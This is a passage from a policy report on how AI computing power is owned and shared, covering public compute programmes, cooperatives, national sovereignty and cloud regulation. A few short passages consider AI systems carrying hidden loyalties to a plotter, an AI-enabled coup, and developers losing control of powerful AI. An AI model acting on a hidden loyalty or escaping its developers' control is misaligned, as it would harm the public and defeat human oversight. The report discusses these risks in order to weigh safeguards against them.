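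Personal ownership therefore protects privacy well but only weakly protects against a coup. To limit people who control millions of chips, other institutions need either substantial computing power of their own or enough legal authority to restrain the owners without matching their computing power.

### More than two choices

Training AI and using it raise different dangers. The risk that developers will lose control of a very powerful AI depends mostly on how many of them can train one and how carefully they do it. The risk of terrorism depends partly on who can use a dangerous model without supervision, and the risk of a seizure of power depends partly on whether some people can use far better AI than everyone else.

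Training can therefore stay concentrated while use is spread widely. ChatGPT already works this way, since one company trains the model and about a billion people use it. Davidson and colleagues go further and want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has sole access. They also recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

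Suppose an army follows the advice to use several suppliers and chooses three, each with an independent 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty in its AI. The chance that all three do is about one in 8,000, so a plotter is much less likely to control the whole system than with one supplier. But the chance that at least one does rises from 5% to about 14%. An army should therefore use several suppliers only if one bad system can't do too much damage by itself. The suppliers must also be independent, which is doubtful if all three run their models in the same company's data centres.

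Concentrated computing power could be held by several companies or by a single state project. Competing companies can check one another, and their customers can leave, but the companies may neglect safety to stay ahead. A single state project could remove competition within a country, but it would also put the most powerful AI under the same people who command the army and the police.

Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures and rate the risks of each. In "light touch", private companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they do now. In "threat of sabotage", countries slow AI development by threatening to attack one another's projects. One of the risks, "bad lock-in", is that harmful values or a harmful government become permanent.

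| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgements by two people who already favour a halt. Someone who thought AI would be easy to control would change most of the first column. Barnett and Scher don't treat concentration as safe in itself. They expect a national project to reduce misuse compared with the light-touch future, but to increase the risks of war and a permanent bad government. They think only a halt makes loss of control unlikely.

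Barnett and Scher's preferred option has a version of the problem that worries Barak, because an international body able to stop AI everywhere would need great power over the world's computers, even if it never built an AI itself. Even under this option, they rate the danger of lock-in as medium.

People in the industry don't divide neatly into two camps either. When the Chinese company Moonshot released an unexpectedly strong open-weight model in July 2026, both Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned against an American crackdown on such models. According to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), citing Bloomberg, Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted open-weight models banned but still called for measures to slow AI development in China.

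### Where informed people disagree

Some of the disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could reduce them:

- **What one person could do.** Supporters of concentration expect AI to help individuals or small groups cause mass deaths. A laboratory trial with current models and more experienced participants would be useful evidence.
- **Whether defenders can keep up.** The answer is probably different for software and for disease, so people who generalise from one to the other will disagree.
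- **How likely developers are to lose control.** If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the number of owners matters mainly because it affects how easily the world can stop. If they are wrong, a long halt would delay a great many benefits for little reason.
- **How soon leaders could do without other people.** A coup carried out by AI is a distant worry if armies and governments will need millions of staff for decades.
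- **Whether governments would use their control well.** Barnett and Scher expect international oversight to prevent disasters. Barak expects people to lose freedoms that they may not get back.

Others are about values, and people could agree on every fact and still be divided:

- **Extinction or tyranny.** Some people would accept a higher risk of lasting dictatorship to reduce the risk of extinction. Others think a permanent dictatorship could be nearly as bad.
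- **Freedom for people who have done nothing wrong.** Almost everyone who wants a powerful computer has a harmless use for it. People disagree about how large a danger must be before the government may restrict all of them because of a few.
- **Who may decide for everyone.** A company in California or a government in Washington can make choices about AI that affect people in every country. Some think this is acceptable if the choices are good, while others think those people are entitled to a say.
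- **Life under a kind ruler.** Amodei has suggested, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. To Barak this looks like a benevolent dictatorship, and he would object to it even if everyone were well looked after.

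## How could large-scale computing be shared without everyone owning it?

If AI comes to do much of the paid work, the people who do it now will need another source of income, and the owners of the computers could end up with most of the money. Owning a gaming PC would not change that, because it has too little computing power to earn much. People have therefore proposed other ways to share large-scale computing. Governments can buy machines for the public, groups can own them jointly, countries can build their own, and regulators can limit what private owners do.

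### Who would be paid for the work?

The economic argument for spreading ownership goes like this:

1. AI becomes able to do most paid work as well as people can, at a lower cost.
2. Employers won't pay a person much more than the AI would cost, so wages fall or jobs disappear.
3. The money that used to pay wages goes to whoever controls what AI needs, and compute is the scarcest of those things.
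4. A few companies own most of the compute, so their shareholders receive most of the money.

Suppose an accounting firm charges $100 for an hour of work. It pays the accountant $60, and the other $40 covers its remaining costs and profit. An AI system then learns to do the same work with computing that costs $5 to supply. This saves $55 an hour, and who keeps that saving depends on competition.

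| Who faces competition | Price to the customer | Who keeps the $55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both the compute owners and the accounting firms | $45 | The customers |
| Only the compute owners | $100 | The accounting firm |
| Only the accounting firms | About $100 | The compute owner, who can charge almost $60 for the AI's work |

The first row is the main reply to the argument. If several companies compete to supply AI, none can charge much more than its costs, and most of the gain reaches users as lower prices. Competition regulators worry that the big cloud companies are preventing this, but the Oxford Internet Institute notes that evidence of anticompetitive behaviour "remains elusive". But Marciniak points out that AI models that appear to compete may all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

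Competition also doesn't replace the accountant's wage, which disappears in every row. Lower prices are most useful to people who still have an income. Marciniak cites economic models in which productivity and inequality rise together because ownership is concentrated and new tasks for people appear too slowly. The accountant also loses bargaining power, since threatening to strike achieves little when the employer can buy the same work for $5.

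The second step of the argument is less certain than it looks. While compute is scarce, its owners will use it for whatever pays best, which leaves other work for people even if AI could do it. If compute became plentiful, AI could take over that work too, but the owners could charge less for compute, so they would do best if AI became very capable while compute stayed scarce.

A government could also tax the owners' profits and pay everyone an income, without changing who owns the chips. This is probably the most direct way to replace lost wages, but it requires a government able and willing to tax companies whose services it needs.

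### Public compute

Most public programmes have the more modest aim of giving researchers and small companies access to computers they couldn't afford. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is one of the best known. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government research funder, started it as a pilot in January 2024. According to NSF, it has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners.

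NAIRR mostly gives people time on machines that other organisations own. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the first machines offered about as much computing power as 5,000 H100s. This figure is only roughly comparable with Epoch AI's H100-equivalents because CSET's method differs a little. Companies have since donated more. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised a million hours of H100 time. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but it equals only about 114 chips running for a year.

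In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for training and support, coordination of the organisations that supply the computers, and a website where researchers can apply. For comparison, Anthropic's deal to rent SpaceX's data centres could cost it up to $41 million a day.

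NAIRR's future also depends on Congress. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it a permanent legal basis, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NAIRR still lacked one in September, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

The European Union has spent more on machines of its own. Its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, owns them together with member states, and by October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", which offer computing time and advice to researchers and companies. The sites vary a lot in size. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. HammerHAI, also in Germany, is a €55 million system funded by EuroHPC, the federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg. HPE, which is building it, advertises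 more than 15 exaflops (15 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for inference. If that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, as is common in such advertising, HammerHAI would equal roughly 2,000 to 4,000 H100s.

The EU also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in January 2026 it changed EuroHPC's rules to let it support them. Private investors would provide much of the money.

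The table compares the four programmes.

| Programme | Who owns the machines | Who decides on access | H100-equivalents | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | Federal agencies, universities and companies | NSF and its partners | About 5,000 at the start | Running as a pilot; new operations centre |
| European AI factories | EuroHPC, member states and host centres | EuroHPC and the host centres | About 24,000 at JUPITER, far fewer at most sites | Some running, others under construction; gigafactories planned |
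| Britain's AI Research Resource | Universities, with government money | Government and its research funding agency | About 5,400 at Isambard-AI in Bristol, the main site | Running; the government wants 20 times as much by 2030 |
| California's CalCompute | Nobody yet | A consortium is to propose rules | None yet | Planning report due by 1 January 2027 |

California created CalCompute in the same law that regulates large training runs, but that part of the law depends on funding from the legislature.

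Public compute helps researchers check companies' claims without asking those companies for computing time. Marciniak worries that universities relying on donated cloud credits will drift towards research that suits the donor. But these programmes mostly serve scientists, students and small companies, and they provide computing time instead of income, so an accountant who had lost a job would have nothing to apply for.

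India has instead tried vouchers that help people rent computing from commercial providers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. A government can start such a scheme quickly because it doesn't have to build anything, but the money goes to the computers' private owners.

### The size of the gap

Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, opened to scientists in November 2026. It can do 20 exaflops at 8 bits, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives:

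20 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10,000 H100-equivalents

OpenAI was using about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, or 170 times as many. Government researchers get only half of Lux's time. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that the rest goes to AMD, the chip maker that supplied Lux's processors and part of the money.

El Capitan in California is probably the largest public machine for AI. It came second in the November ranking of supercomputers reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, and is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. OpenAI's fleet was about 40 times as large.

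Checking 1% of OpenAI's work would take 17,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Lux could provide. JUPITER could provide them, but its scientists would have to give up most of their time on the machine.

The US government is planning something larger. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago (ITPro, *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*). That would be about 230,000 H100-equivalents, a little over an eighth of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they might help build a centre of this size. It expected the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private money within 18 months (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*).

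At that price, public compute starts to depend on the companies it is supposed to be an alternative to. Investors who put in $6 billion will want some of the computing time, a share of the revenue, or both. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official quoted in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, accepts that her agency will be "priced out of" the most powerful equipment. She wants researchers to have equipment one level down, close enough to the frontier that an idea tested on it can still grow into something big.

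### Shared ownership

A cooperative gives control to the people who use the machines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies such arrangements using the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom found communities that had looked after a shared resource for centuries by making and enforcing their own rules. Her findings contradicted the common assumption that users would ruin any shared resource unless a private owner or the state controlled it.

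She identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tend to have. For a shared computer, the most important are probably clear membership, a fair balance between what members contribute and what they take, a say in changing the rules, and penalties that start small and increase with repeated abuse.

By this standard, public compute is only partly shared. Garrido-Merchán thinks NAIRR falls short because officials decide who is eligible and how much computing time they get, while users can only advise. EuroHPC has the same weakness, although it divides decisions well between local and higher levels, which is another of Ostrom's features.

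Suppose ten universities form a cooperative and buy 128 servers with eight Nvidia B300s each. Using the earlier figure of about $1 million per server over five years, each university would pay about $2.6 million a year. Together they would own 1,024 chips, or about 2,300 H100-equivalents. Each university's share would be about 102 chips, but members could take turns using all of them. A job that would take a year on 102 chips would take about five weeks on all 1,024, if it divides well among the machines.

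If the members worked together, they could do 10²⁵ training operations, about half of what GPT-4 took, in five or six months. That is a serious research project, but it wouldn't produce a frontier model in 2026. The members would also have to agree on what to train, and they couldn't use the machines for anything else in the meantime.

NSF is now encouraging something similar through a $100 million programme, announced in 2026, for up to ten regional hubs in which universities, states, charities and companies pool money and equipment. NSF's share pays mainly for coordination and training, so the members have to provide the computers themselves, and the largest contributors may want the most say.

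Garrido-Merchán considers compute the hardest part of AI to share because its owners can easily measure use and refuse access. He also argues that sharing one part is not enough. If people pool their machines to train a model but a company keeps the weights, they gain no power. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, avoided this problem. An international group of researchers trained it on a public supercomputer in France and published the weights in 2022, though under a licence that restricts some uses.

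A cooperative could also pay its surplus to its members, as credit unions (banks owned by their customers) already do. Data cooperatives copy the idea. But a compute cooperative would have to compete with hyperscalers that get bulk discounts and keep their chips busier. Members would have to value control enough to pay somewhat more for it, at least until the hyperscalers raised their prices.

### National ownership

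Governments may mean quite different things by "compute sovereignty". In *人工智能计算主权*, a study of who controls AI data centres, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three questions: whether the machines are in the country, whether a domestic company owns them, and where the company that designed the chips is based.

Brazil can tax and inspect an Amazon data centre in São Paulo, but Amazon is an American company, so the US government can give it orders. The data centre's AI chips also come from American companies, whether Nvidia or Amazon itself.

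Hawkins and colleagues examined nine cloud companies that together had about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had AI chips in 132 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, in 33 countries. The EU had 27 of these regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running models, not training them.

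Only the United States, China and a few European countries also had a domestic owner. The study would have missed small local cloud companies, so a few other countries may be slightly better off than this suggests. It also counted regions instead of chips, so a small European site counted as much as an enormous one in Virginia.

A data center's location affects taxes, jobs and electricity bills, and it makes some laws easier to enforce. Ownership matters more when governments are in conflict. Under the US CLOUD Act, American companies must hand over data they control wherever they store it, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains, and Chinese companies have to help their country's intelligence services. A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would protect the most sensitive government work from such demands by setting levels of sovereignty for cloud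 services. According to the same article, the protected services will probably cost more and, at first, do less.

American companies also sell products for worried governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. It found that they can increase local control over data and equipment, but often only rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

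Full independence would require a country to have its own chip designers, chip factories, cloud companies and AI developers. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* calls this infeasible for most nations. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", which means finding out where a country depends on others, using several suppliers, and insisting on technical standards that make it easy to switch between them.

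Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* adds that countries outside the United States and China should pool a modest amount of compute as a fallback. If a foreign supplier cuts off a government, a reserve that keeps its hospitals' AI running for a few months gives it time to negotiate, whereas without one it would have to accept the supplier's terms almost immediately.

A state-owned data centre can exclude the country's own citizens as easily as Amazon can, and a government that owns the chips may find it easier to spy on the people who use them.

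### Rules for private owners

The fourth approach leaves the machines with their owners but limits what those owners can do. It applies to far more compute than the other approaches. The five largest American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than 300 times as many as El Capitan. Owners still decide who gets access, but regulators can forbid some kinds of decisions.

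The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud company. A customer can't be required to give more than two months' notice, and the company then normally has 30 days to complete the move. The company can charge only what the switch costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching at all.

Those charges matter most to customers with a lot of data. At five cents a gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes costs $50,000, but moving a 4-bit copy of even Mistral Large 4 would cost only about $26. Someone who rents chips to run an open-weight model could therefore already switch providers cheaply. A business that uses a closed model can take its data and prompts, but the law doesn't oblige the developer to hand over the weights.

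Britain's competition authority finished an inquiry into cloud computing in July 2025. It found that competition was not working well and that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the British market. It objected to switching fees, technical barriers and the prices Microsoft charges for using its software on rivals' clouds. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers over digital companies against both firms, but imposed no remedies itself.

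In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish them in about a year. Gatekeepers must follow stricter rules or face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The Commission also began to examine whether those rules suit cloud computing, since legislators wrote them largely for app stores, search engines and social networks.

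In the accounting example, successful rules of this kind would move the economy towards the first row, where customers keep the $55. But the rules can't create chips, so a legal right to leave Amazon is of little use to a large AI project that can't find enough capacity elsewhere.

### Universal basic compute

In a May 2024 podcast, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of the computing power behind a future model, which he called GPT-7. People could use their share, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research. He presented this as a possible alternative to a universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone in cash.

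The slices would be tiny today. Divided among 8.2 billion people, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would give each person about 18 seconds of H100 time a day. If an hour of H100 time sells for $3, that is worth less than $6 a year. Dividing all the AI chips in the world would give each person about three and a half minutes a day, worth around $64 a year. These figures don't refute Altman, who was talking about a future in which compute is much more plentiful and can do much more valuable work, but a slice can't replace anyone's wages yet.

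The value of a slice would also fall as compute became cheaper, unless AI could do more valuable things with it. Someone who needed to pay rent would have to sell their slice, probably to a company, while billions of other people were selling theirs. Cash would be simpler for that person, but compute would be better for someone who wanted to use AI that a company might otherwise refuse to sell.

Altman's proposal distributes the use of the machines but not their ownership. A person with a slice would not have a shareholder's claim on OpenAI's profits, or any vote that came with shares. OpenAI would still choose which model ran on the chips, what it refused to do and what it recorded.

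### If the operator changes the terms

If the operator of the machines announces that it will halve everyone's access next month, or forbid some research it used to allow, people's options depend on what rights they hold.

| Holder | What they can do | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher with time on a public machine | Appeal, complain to legislators, or apply to another programme | Officials set the rules, and a new government can cut the budget |
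| Member of a cooperative | Vote against the change or help replace the managers | The other members may outvote them |
| Government with a foreign company's data centre on its soil | Threaten fines, or seize the building | The owner can disable the software, and its home government can block new chips |
| EU customer of a private cloud | Move to another company under the Data Act | Other companies may have no spare chips |
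| Person with a slice of universal basic compute | Sell the slice or complain | The operator decides what the slice includes |

Cooperative members have the strongest position in principle, but they share very little compute. Cloud customers can use far more, and two large competitors with spare capacity might protect them better than a vote would.

Writing the terms down in advance could strengthen several of these positions. A government that subsidises a private data centre could require the owner to reserve a fixed share of its computing time for public use for ten years, and to pay compensation if it breaks the agreement. A law creating universal basic compute could let people use their share with any provider, so that OpenAI would have to compete for it.
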